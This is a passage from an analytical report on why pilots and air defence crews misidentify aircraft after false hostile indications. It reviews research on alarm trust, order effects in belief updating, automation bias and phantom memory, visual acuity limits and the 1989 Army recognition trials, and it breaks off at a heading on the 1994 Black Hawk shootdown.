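Many pairs of systems probably fall between these extremes. The likelihood ratio of the second indication depends only on contacts that the first system has already flagged. Suppose that the second system flags 95% of the real threats among them, but a shared weakness makes it flag 60% of the harmless contacts too. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 38%.

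Using separate equipment doesn't guarantee independent indications, because the fault may be in the contact itself. If a fighter and a ground battery both get no reply from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, both results come from the same fault. A controller who reads out a label that the pilot can already see adds no evidence. Looking at the aircraft can add some, provided the label hasn't influenced what the pilot sees. Data links often pass on a label without the reasons for it, so a pilot with two matching indications may not know whether the right figure is closer to 28% or 88%.

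### Compliance and reliance

The calculations so far treat each indication separately, but crews also learn from earlier ones. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) uses the example of a smoke detector. People comply with it if they leave the building when it goes off, and rely on it if they stay inside while it is quiet.

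In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance, since false alarms make later alarms less believable but don't make silence a less trustworthy sign of safety. The "cry wolf" effect is the loss of compliance after repeated false alarms, when people respond slowly or not at all.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students; a journal version followed in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range. This happened in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm, and the other three each had a different one. The students knew beforehand whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

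| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average time to respond to a failure | Students' *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms did worse on the gauge than those with no alarm. They were slower to comply, taking 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. Misses did not have this effect, and students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds on the few occasions when it sounded.

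False alarms reduced reliance too. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But they tracked the target poorly in the seconds before any alarm, apparently because they were checking the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none. Students whose alarm was prone to misses averaged 182, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses because they weaken both compliance and reliance.

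The alarm's very high error rate may explain some of this. It sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student could reasonably look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because early looks should have sped up the students' responses, which were instead slower. That objection doesn't seem decisive, since a student who distrusted the alarm might check the gauge both before and after it sounded.

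Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used less extreme alarms that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, after a red cue that meant "threat" or a green one that meant "no threat". In two groups, the green cue was correct 90% of the time. The group whose red cue was correct 95% of the time relied on the green cue, but the group whose red cue was correct only 75% of the time showed no measurable reliance on it. Changing the accuracy of the green cue had no clear effect on how far students complied with the red one.

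Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may arise because people are more afraid of missing something themselves, so they stop relying on the system's silence as soon as they lose trust in it for any reason. The possibility that people notice false alarms more easily than misses does less to explain the result, because the students in this experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error easy to see. The students would have scored better if they had been less cautious and simply followed the cues, even the less accurate ones.

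Jackson, Sato and colleagues also made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (February 2026). Sixty-eight people used a collision avoidance aid to monitor simulated drones. According to Yamani, one of the researchers, one version of the aid was always right and three were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses.

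False alarms and misses lowered people's trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms, as the simple theory predicts. In Yamani's analysis, lower trust helped to explain the fall in compliance but not the fall in reliance. People may have kept checking a silent aid because they had seen it miss things, whatever they thought of it overall.

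These results weaken the claim that false alarms are generally worse, but they don't refute it. Yamani reports that misses lowered reliance more than false alarms did, but false alarms may also have lowered it somewhat. He also calls the error rates of around 30% in experiments like this one unrealistically high.

### Controllers and real aircraft

Air traffic controllers get false alarms in their work with real aircraft. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close.

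Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that false alarms taught controllers to ignore alerts. A higher share of false alerts at a facility was not linked to more late or missing responses to true ones, or to more aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

The students' and controllers' alarms were about equally likely to be correct. In Dixon's experiment, 40 of the 72 alarms given to the students in the false-alarm-prone group were correct, a positive predictive value of 56%. For the controllers the figure was 53%. So the share of false alarms can't by itself explain why one group responded slowly and the other didn't.

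More likely, the controllers were already watching the traffic and could often see a conflict developing, so they lost little by distrusting an alert. For each alarm, the students had to choose between trusting it and looking away from a demanding task to read a difficult gauge. A pilot with a beyond-visual-range indication is in some ways worse off than the students, since there may be no raw evidence to check. The field study is therefore weak evidence that pilots are immune to the cry-wolf effect. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

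Other studies of controllers' alerts give even higher figures, partly because some count nuisance alarms. These alarms may be correct, but the controller doesn't need them, perhaps because they concern a problem the controller has already dealt with. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities were nuisances. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91%.

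In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. A controller who ignored every alert, including the two for real conflicts, would have been right more than 99% of the time.

### Too much trust in one alarm, too little in many

Whether false alarms do more harm than misses seems to depend on what the person is doing and how the researchers measure harm. Dixon and colleagues measured performance on two competing tasks and found that false alarms did more harm. Jackson and colleagues measured trust and behaviour and found that each type of error had a different effect. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) that suggests misses do more harm. A few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance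 fell only after a larger increase in false alarms.

Results for drivers are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that people ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. It also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

People can trust a single alarm too much and still trust the system too little over many alarms, so the cry wolf evidence does not conflict with the shootdowns, in which crews apparently believed a false indication too readily. Students in Dixon's study hesitated over correct alarms but also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false ones, although they knew to expect false alarms and had a gauge that showed nothing wrong.

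Misreading the gauge probably explains only part of this. If the students without an alarm had no bias towards or against reporting a failure, their *d*′ of 3.03 implies that they reported failures in about 6% of the trials where nothing was wrong. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms did so in about 12 of 40 such trials, or 30%. The alarm seems to have led them to make commission errors, in which people act on a wrong automated cue although other evidence contradicts it or is missing.

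To learn from a false alarm, people also have to find out that it was false. The students in Dixon's experiment got feedback after every trial, when the screen flashed green or red. A pilot who turns away from a supposed missile radar may never learn what it was. An air defence crew that seldom sees a hostile label has little experience of how often the label is wrong, so it may find its first false alarm in a real war quite convincing.

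Unreliable equipment may make people trust reliable equipment less. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two simulated drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. A radar warning receiver that often gives false alarms might therefore make a pilot slower to believe a good missile warning system, though the experiment did not involve flying a fighter.

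Experience can also mislead a crew when the base rate changes. With the system in the first example, a crew in a quiet month would learn that about seven in ten indications are false. If an attack then raised the number of hostile contacts tenfold, about eight in ten would be correct, and the crew's habit of waiting could be fatal. A crew that trains for a mass attack and then works among friendly aircraft has the opposite problem. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation and its operators' training to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq in 2003, the same operators faced about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

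## How an early indication shapes what the operator concludes

A pilot who has just heard "hostile" should be more suspicious of an approaching aircraft than a pilot who has heard nothing, because even an indication that is probably false is evidence. The indication becomes a problem when the pilot gives it more weight than it deserves.

An early indication can mislead a pilot in four ways. The pilot may give the label too much weight against other evidence, or may reinterpret later evidence to fit it, so that a blurred tail looks like the tail of the expected fighter. A cue can also direct the pilot's eyes to one place, so that they miss evidence elsewhere. The pilot may also remember confirming signs that were never there. An outside observer sees the same mistaken shot in every case, but the cause affects whether a second look would help. It could prevent the error if the pilot hasn't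 checked, but might do little for a pilot who sees what they expect to see.

### The belief-adjustment model

*Order Effects in Belief Updating* (Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, 1992) sets out the best-known account of how the order of evidence affects judgement. In its belief-adjustment model, a person starts with some belief and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn call the belief before each adjustment the anchor. Their anchor therefore changes with every new cue, whereas anchoring in the everyday sense means sticking too closely to the first one.

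Let the belief be the probability that a contact is hostile, and give each cue a strength between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the model is:

after a hostile cue: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)

after a friendly cue: new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

A hostile cue raises the pilot's belief that the aircraft is hostile by part of the gap between that belief and certainty, and a friendly cue lowers the belief by part of its current value. Suppose a pilot starts with a belief of 0.5 and receives one hostile and one friendly cue, each with a strength of 0.6.

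| Order of cues | Start | After the first cue | After the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, then friendly | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Friendly, then hostile | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The pilot has the same two facts in both cases but leans towards "friend" in one and "enemy" in the other. The friendly cue removes 60% of the pilot's current belief that the aircraft is an enemy, so it lowers a belief of 0.8 by 0.48 but a belief of 0.5 by only 0.30. In this simple form, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two cues' strengths, here 0.36, whatever the pilot believed at the start. A pilot who began at 0.28 would finish at about 0.28 or 0.64. If one of the cues had a strength of only 0.1, the gap would shrink to 0.06.

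A cue that raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 0.5 to 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4. An equally strong friendly cue has a ratio of one quarter, so the two cancel out and Bayes' rule gives 0.5 whichever comes first. *Order Effects in Human Belief Revision* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 1999) notes that Bayes' theorem does not allow for order effects. A conclusion that depends on which cue came first therefore suggests a mistake, provided that the order itself carries no information.

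The model predicts no order effect when all the cues agree. Two hostile cues of strength 0.6 raise the pilot's belief in a threat from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.92, and two hostile cues of different strengths give the same result whichever comes first. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected earlier evidence to dominate in some situations, such as long sequences in which people grow less sensitive to each new item.

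However, the model predicts that when a pilot takes in a few conflicting cues and updates after each one, the last cue dominates. Psychologists call this a recency effect. When the first cue dominates, they call it a primacy effect. In an intercept, the last cue is usually the sight of the aircraft. If the model accounted for everything that shapes the pilot's judgment, an early false label would do little harm once the pilot got a proper look.

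Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, tested the prediction on 40 students using a simulator of a warship's combat information centre, where officers direct the ship's defence. In each of 50 trials, an unknown aircraft approached the ship, and the student learned whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as an airliner. Half the students always received the route information first, and the other half always received the radio result first. Each student then called the aircraft friendly or hostile and found out whether they were right.

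The cues in this experiment had the same strength as those in the worked example. Either cue alone, if favourable, meant an 80% chance that the aircraft was friendly. If both were favourable the chance was 94%, and if they disagreed it was 50%. When an aircraft was off the route but identified itself as an airliner, students who received the radio reply last were more likely to call it friendly. When an aircraft was on the route but didn't answer, there was a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant.

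Zhang and colleagues then gave the students a questionnaire about an off-route aircraft that identified itself as an airliner. After each fact, the students rated how likely the aircraft was to be friendly. Their final ratings leaned toward the last fact much more clearly than their earlier decisions had, even though by then they had learned most of the true probabilities from experience.

The students learned the value of the route fairly accurately but underrated the radio reply, perhaps, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, because the aircraft's crew could be lying. Students who had always received the route first in training rated the off-route aircraft as more hostile in the questionnaire, possibly because they had come to treat the route as the main evidence and the reply as secondary. That would be a primacy effect acquired over many trials, in addition to the recency effect within each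 trial.

Practice may remove the recency effect. On another tactical task, Wang and colleagues found the effect at the start of the experiment but not after more training trials. They attribute this to confidence, since somebody who has seen many cases holds a belief more firmly and doesn't overreact to the newest cue. This seems helpful as long as the practice resembled the real situation.

### When the newest fact can be explained away

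*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) describes an experiment in which serving Patriot air defence officers worked on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified contacts differently and took different engagement actions depending on the order in which they received the same information. The difference in engagement actions is more worrying, because an order effect that only changed questionnaire ratings might never change a decision to fire.

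The direction of the effect did not always match the simple model. In a talk on this research, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman said that it depends on whether the officer can explain away the most recent fact. If so, the officer's conclusion follows the earlier facts; otherwise, it follows the latest one. Adelman also reported that the order of the facts changed how experienced personnel interpreted them, whether they worked alone or in two-person teams.

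Suppose an officer sees a contact flying down a safe corridor and takes it for a friend. When it leaves the corridor, the officer can attribute this to damage or bad weather. Another officer first sees a contact outside the corridor, suspects an enemy, and then sees it fly in. This officer can decide that the enemy is using the corridor as cover. Each explanation is sensible in itself, but both officers have given the newest fact little weight and kept their first impression.

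A missing reply to an IFF challenge has many innocent explanations, so an officer who already believes that a contact is friendly can easily discount it, while one who believes the contact is hostile has no reason to look for those explanations. A valid reply to an encrypted challenge would be much harder to explain away, so by Adelman's account it should strongly affect the officer's conclusion even if it comes last.

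Not all of this is clearly bias. An aircraft that leaves a corridor and then turns towards a missile battery has behaved differently from one that turns away from the battery and then joins a corridor. The order of events here is evidence about the pilot's intentions, so an officer may be right to react differently to the two histories. Perrin and colleagues (2001), who studied US Navy officers, considered a similar objection, that experienced people who change their answer with the order of the facts may be matching the situation to a familiar pattern.

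An experimenter can separate the two explanations by varying when the operator learns each fact while keeping the aircraft's behaviour the same. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this, because the route and the radio reply could be checked in either order without changing what the aircraft had done. Pattern matching is therefore a poor explanation for that result, but the participants were students. It is a more plausible explanation for officers, who have many more patterns to match.

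There is some evidence that experience helps people revise a judgement at the right moment. The U.S. Army Research Institute had groups of soldiers assess the risk in a series of images, then watch as more information arrived. They could stop the scenario whenever the new information changed their assessment. Experienced groups were more likely to stop when a highly informative cue was present, but only in operational scenarios, which were familiar to them, and not in medical ones. A false threat indication in an otherwise ordinary sky may be closer to the unfamiliar case, at least for crews who have trained mostly on scenarios where the attack is real.

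Navy officers did less well in simulator tests that Morrison, Kelly and colleagues report in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*. The scenarios were tense peacekeeping missions close to shore, where a ship has to sort possible attackers from other traffic. Some officers kept their initial threat assessment throughout the scenario regardless of new information. This is anchoring in the everyday sense, and the opposite of what the students did. These officers may have explained away each new fact by finding an innocent or sinister reading that fit their first assessment, or they may have simply not paid attention to the new facts. Their unchanged assessments can't show which happened.

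The same process could affect what a pilot sees. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and a hostile label with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises this to 80%. The pilot then glimpses the aircraft, but it is too far away to recognise. If a friend and an enemy would look the same at that distance, the probability should stay at 80%. But if the label makes the blurred shape look like an enemy fighter, and the pilot treats that impression as new evidence of equal strength, the pilot counts the label twice and the estimate rises to 94%.

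The pilot would not sense the mistake, because the resemblance would seem to be part of the view. If the pilot then reports a visual identification to the controller who supplied the label, the controller may treat the report as independent confirmation and also become more confident.

### Following the aid instead of the gauges

An operator may miss contrary evidence because they never look at it. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, spent several years measuring how often this happens. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on part of that work, describes an experiment with 80 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago.

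Each student worked on a single screen that represented a much simplified cockpit. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, followed their position on a map, watched four gauges, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid, which displayed messages in a corner of the screen telling them when to press a button. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were 100% accurate.

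The eight trials included 100 events. In six of these events the aid gave no message although something had happened, and in another six it gave the student an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six with no message from the aid | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | – |
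| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, though the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, like agreeing with a false alarm, as students did in Dixon's experiment.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the work as a warning about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". That reading leaves out the aid's overall benefit. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the faulty ones. But adding up correct responses treats every error as equally serious, which might be fair for pressing the wrong button but is plainly unsuitable for firing a missile.

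The students' errors don't seem to come from overestimating the aid's accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, but the students guessed 82% on average and still followed its instructions. Apparently, a person can know that an aid is often wrong and still not see a need to check any particular message.

Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka writes at one point that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which is the opposite of this result. The correlation doesn't show that distrust prevents errors, because a student who checked the gauges often would catch more of the aid's mistakes and so rate it as less reliable.

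Skitka distinguishes between two possible explanations for a commission error. People may act before looking for other information, or they may notice the other information and discount it in favour of the automation. The students' responses could fit either. For a pilot, this would be the difference between firing without looking at the other aircraft and looking at it but believing the display.

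Cues can also draw attention away from things they don't mark. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) had people look for targets in terrain while a head-mounted display marked some of the targets. The cues helped people find targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. A symbol on a fighter pilot's visor could similarly help the pilot find the marked aircraft while making it easier to overlook another one that would have explained the warning.

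An audible alert can interrupt a pilot's other tasks as well as direct the pilot's attention. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while monitoring a display of nearby traffic. There was some evidence that audible alerts pulled them away from the tracking task. A threat tone in a headset might therefore take up some of the few seconds a pilot has to look outside, even if the pilot then rejects the warning.

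People seem especially prone to error the first time a dependable system fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people an aid that worked correctly many times and then failed. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice did. The order matters here too, but over weeks or months of use instead of within a single intercept. When the first false indication appears, the operator may have seen many correct ones and have no recent practice at disagreeing with the system.

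Time pressure makes checking less thorough. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes an experiment in which pilots diagnosed a problem from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. Conflicts made the pilots take longer, look at more information and recheck it. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were right less often. Time pressure did more harm when the information conflicted. A pilot who sees a friendly-looking aircraft that has been labeled hostile has conflicting information and little time to resolve it.

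### Remembering signs that were not there

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied professional pilots trained on "glass cockpits", in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that didn't exist. In one case, a message falsely indicated an engine fire.

Pilots shut down an engine in response to a fire indication. When they explained the decision afterwards, they "remembered" several other indicators that had confirmed the fire, but none of these had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and reports it in both the 1998 study and a 2001 study of crews.

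Shutting the engine down may have been reasonable. An aircraft with more than one engine can usually fly without one of them, whereas an ignored engine fire may destroy it, so a careful pilot might act on a warning that is probably false. The same reasoning would not apply to launching a missile, because a pilot can't undo a launch and the other aircraft may be friendly. The shutdowns alone are therefore weak evidence of whether these pilots would fire on an aircraft labeled hostile.

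Remembering indicators that were absent is harder to excuse than acting on the warning alone, which a pilot could defend as the safe choice. The false memory is an error however dangerous a fire would be, and it suggests that the warning had changed what the pilot believed the evidence was.

It is uncertain whether the false perception formed before or after the pilot acted. The pilot might have seen the confirming signs, in some sense, before shutting down the engine, and the false perception could then have contributed to the decision. Or the pilot might have acted on the message alone and filled in the reasons later, while trying to give a sensible account. Phantom memory would be a cause of mistaken shots only in the first case, and interviews after the flight can't easily show which case occurred.

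A pilot who shoots down a friendly aircraft after a false warning may sincerely remember enemy markings or a threatening turn, and a second crew member who heard the same warning may remember them too. Their testimony would be honest, but it would not show investigators that the markings or the turn were real. Recorded video or cockpit data can settle what was visible, but not what the pilot noticed.

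Mosier explains phantom memory as a search for coherence, meaning a consistent picture across the instruments. Comparing instruments is often the only check available in a modern cockpit, since a pilot usually can't see an engine or feel the aircraft's exact position. When the displays agree, the pilot can generally trust them. But a pilot who expects a coherent picture may see one that isn't there, and Mosier suggests that experienced pilots can be more prone to this because their expectations are stronger.

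Her example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg, France, in 1992. Investigators believed that the crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which a very similar-looking setting meant a steeper descent of 3,300 feet a minute. It descended at almost exactly that rate and hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The number on the panel matched what the pilots expected. Only the mode was wrong, and they would have had to check it separately.

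A "hostile" symbol on a pilot's display might seem credible if it matches the controller's call and the data link. All three can still be wrong if they come from one faulty track.

### Accountability and a second crew member

Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance to see whether they would check more carefully, and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors.

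Mosier reads this as a sign that accountability encourages more careful analysis. That may be so, but the researchers found the link only when they re-examined the data, and they had not controlled which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots might both check more and describe themselves as accountable. The comparison that could show cause and effect had no clear result.

A second person seems a more promising safeguard. If one person follows a wrong instruction 54% of the time, two people checking independently should both miss the error only about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the same screen and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other work.

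Across all conditions, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions (54%), and Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone. Pairs were also no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to report. In a published account of crew research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise concluded that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error. Of the changes that Skitka tested, only training about automation bias reduced commission errors.

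The calculation probably fails because the two people were not independent. Both saw the aid's message at the same time and could take it as a reason not to check. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, and a student who was busy with sums might well have left the gauges to the pilot. Some co-pilots may also have noticed the error but not spoken up before the pilot pressed the button. These students were new to the task and had no procedure for challenging each other, so an experienced crew might do better. Still, Skitka reports that a related NASA simulation with two-person crews of real pilots also found automation bias, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

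Adelman found something similar in two-person Patriot teams. A second officer who received the facts in the same order is likely to share the first impression, and so to explain later information the same way. Someone who joined later, or who had not yet heard the label, would be a better check.

### From the simulator to air combat

None of these experiments tested a pilot who received a false hostile label and then looked at a real aircraft through a canopy. Most of the detailed figures come from students at computer screens. The Patriot officers and glass-cockpit pilots were much more like fighter pilots, but they too worked in simulators, where nobody could die from a mistake. The error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a fighter pilot would fire on a friendly aircraft.

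Pilots could be either more or less likely than the students in Skitka's study to trust a false indication. The students met a faulty or missing message in 12 of 100 events and could have learned to be careful, while a pilot might serve for years before seeing a false hostile label. But a pilot has much more reason to care about a missile than the students had to care about any one button press, and fear may prompt the pilot to check again or to fire sooner.

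Skitka's students could have settled each question with a quick look at gauges they knew to be perfect, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Few pilots in an intercept have evidence that good. A distant aircraft can be blurred, badly lit or nose-on, which leaves much more room for a label to influence what the pilot sees.

Pilots may treat a view outside differently from a display. Mosier cites an earlier analysis of pilots' incident reports, in which pilots who met other traffic in good visibility tended to react directly to what they saw. Pilots dealing with equipment problems were more likely to compare one indicator with another. A pilot who gets a clear view of a familiar aircraft may recognise it at once, without weighing it against the display's label.

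Based on the belief-adjustment model and the Patriot research, a clear view of the other aircraft should usually override an earlier label, because it is the last cue and is hard to explain away. If the view is poor, the pilot can easily read it as whatever the label led them to expect, so the label should prevail. Pilots would therefore be most vulnerable to a false indication at distances where they can see an aircraft but can't yet tell what it is.

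## What a pilot can identify by eye

A pilot can usually see that an aircraft is there well before being able to tell what it is. This is partly because of how small a distant aircraft looks. An arcminute is one-sixtieth of a degree, and a person with normal sight can separate details about 1 arcminute apart. For a distant aircraft,

apparent width in arcminutes ≈ 3,438 × actual width ÷ distance

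An F-15's wingspan is about 13 metres, so it covers about 9 arcminutes at 5 kilometres and 22 at 2 kilometres. For comparison, someone with normal sight can read eye-chart letters as small as 5 arcminutes tall.

| Distance | Apparent width of a 13-metre wingspan | Smallest separation the eye can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 2 arcminutes | 5.8 m |
| 10 km | 4.5 arcminutes | 2.9 m |
| 5 km | 9 arcminutes | 1.5 m |
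| 2 km | 22 arcminutes | 0.6 m |
| 1 km | 45 arcminutes | 0.3 m |

At 5 kilometres, a pilot may see something with wings, but tail fins or fuel tanks less than 1.5 metres apart merge into one shape. Markings are harder to make out. A half-metre letter on the side of an aircraft is as easy to read as the smallest line of an eye chart only if the pilot is within about 340 metres and the letter stands out as sharply as black print on white.

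A pilot needs to see much less detail to notice an aircraft than to recognise it. People can see a star, which has no visible width, because it is brighter than the sky around it. Similarly, a pilot can notice an aircraft as a dark speck when its parts are far too small to tell apart. To recognise the aircraft, the pilot has to make out parts that differ between types, such as the tail.

The wingspan figures also assume that the pilot has a good view of the wings. From straight ahead, the wings appear as a thin edge, often too thin to see at 5 kilometres. That leaves only the body, perhaps 3 metres across, which covers 2 arcminutes.

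A pilot can't identify an aircraft's type from its apparent size alone. A Russian-built MiG-29 fighter has a wingspan of about 11.4 metres, so at 1,750 metres it looks as wide as an F-15 at 2,000 metres. Both have two engines and two tail fins. Radar can supply the distance, but the pilot still has to find some difference in shape to tell them apart.

Against a bright sky, an aircraft often appears as a dark outline without colours or markings, and against broken ground it may have hardly any outline. Haze makes both worse because it scatters light into the line of sight. For a dark object seen against the horizon, the usual approximation is

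remaining contrast = original contrast × *e*^(−3.9 × distance ÷ visibility)

When visibility is 10 kilometres, an aircraft keeps 46% of its contrast when seen from 2 kilometres away, but only 14% from 5 kilometres. Speed limits how long the pilot can wait for a better view. Two jets closing head-on at 500 metres a second go from 5 kilometres apart to 2 kilometres in six seconds.

### Recognition trials with air defence soldiers

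In the summer and autumn of 1989, the US Army tested how well air defence soldiers identified model aircraft over a desert range in New Mexico (Barber, 1990, *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria Development and Validation*). The soldiers were crews of three weapons, including the shoulder-fired Stinger missile and the Vulcan gun. The models were one-fifth or one-seventh of full size, and Barber converts the distances to full scale.

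The soldiers had good conditions. The weather was clear, the aircraft appeared against the sky, and each crew knew roughly where to look. They searched with the naked eye and then used binoculars to identify what they found. IFF always returned "unknown", so they had to rely on sight.

In the summer trial, Stinger crews noticed approaching planes at 9.4 kilometres on average but identified them only at 3.8 kilometres. At the speed the models simulated, a plane crossed that gap in roughly 20 seconds. Vulcan crews noticed planes at 6.3 kilometres and identified them at 2.5. Their gun had a range of only about 2 kilometres, and Barber thinks they waited for a better view, so these distances reflect the crews' choices as well as the limits of their eyesight.

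Real aircraft would probably have been harder to see than the scale models in the trials. A one-seventh scale model at a simulated 9.4 kilometres was only 1.3 kilometres away, so there was much less air to reduce its contrast. With a visibility of 32 kilometres, about the minimum for the trials, the model would have kept about 85% of its contrast, while a real aircraft 9.4 kilometres away would have kept about a third.

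The Stinger crews were far better at identifying enemies than friends:

| Aircraft and trial | Hostile aircraft correctly identified | Friendly aircraft correctly identified | Friendly aircraft fired on (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, summer | 98% | 43% | 50% |
| Planes, autumn | 95% | 69% | 18% |
| Helicopters, summer | 84% | 47% | 39% |
| Helicopters, autumn | 95% | 37% | 44% |

When crews failed to identify a friendly aircraft correctly, they had sometimes called it hostile and sometimes not identified it at all. The last column is a better guide to how often they called a friend hostile, because the rules in force allowed them to fire only at aircraft they had identified as hostile. It may still be too low, since a crew could call a friend hostile and not fire in time. The samples were also small. Only ten Stinger teams took part in the summer, and the only friendly plane they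 saw was the A-7, an American attack jet.

The pattern was similar for the other weapons. Across both trials, crews correctly identified between 75% and 95% of hostile helicopters, depending on the weapon, but only 37% to 56% of friendly ones. Barber attributes this to soldiers calling an aircraft hostile when they were in doubt. If so, the high scores on hostile helicopters are weak evidence that the crews recognised them, because a crew that called everything hostile would have identified every hostile helicopter correctly.

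That habit made some sense in these trials, because about 14 of the 20 aircraft in the summer scenarios for Stinger crews were hostile types, and the crews were working under the warning level for an attack that is imminent or already under way. Where most aircraft are friendly, the same habit would lead to many more mistakes.

Some errors came from similar shapes. Crews did poorly at identifying two American helicopters, the CH-3 and the AH-64, which resemble the Soviet Mi-8 and Mi-28. They identified the Soviet Mi-24 (NATO name Hind) best of all the helicopters, and it was one of the most familiar types from training. Familiarity helps crews recognize a type, but it could also make a well-known enemy type the first one that comes to mind.

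Recent, intensive practice predicted accuracy better than rank or years of service did. Barber also criticises the Army's training pictures, which were flat, high-contrast close-ups from few angles. A soldier could learn to name the aircraft in every picture and still struggle to identify one that appeared as a small grey shape in the sky.

When several helicopters appeared, crews identified the second and third faster than the first, but performed worse on them. Barber attributes this to time pressure.

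Unlike the soldiers, pilots can fly closer to an aircraft, but they may have to identify it without binoculars, against the ground, while flying at high speed. The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to pilots. Pilots could well share the soldiers' tendency to call an aircraft hostile when in doubt, because a pilot who expects an attack has the same reason to do so.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

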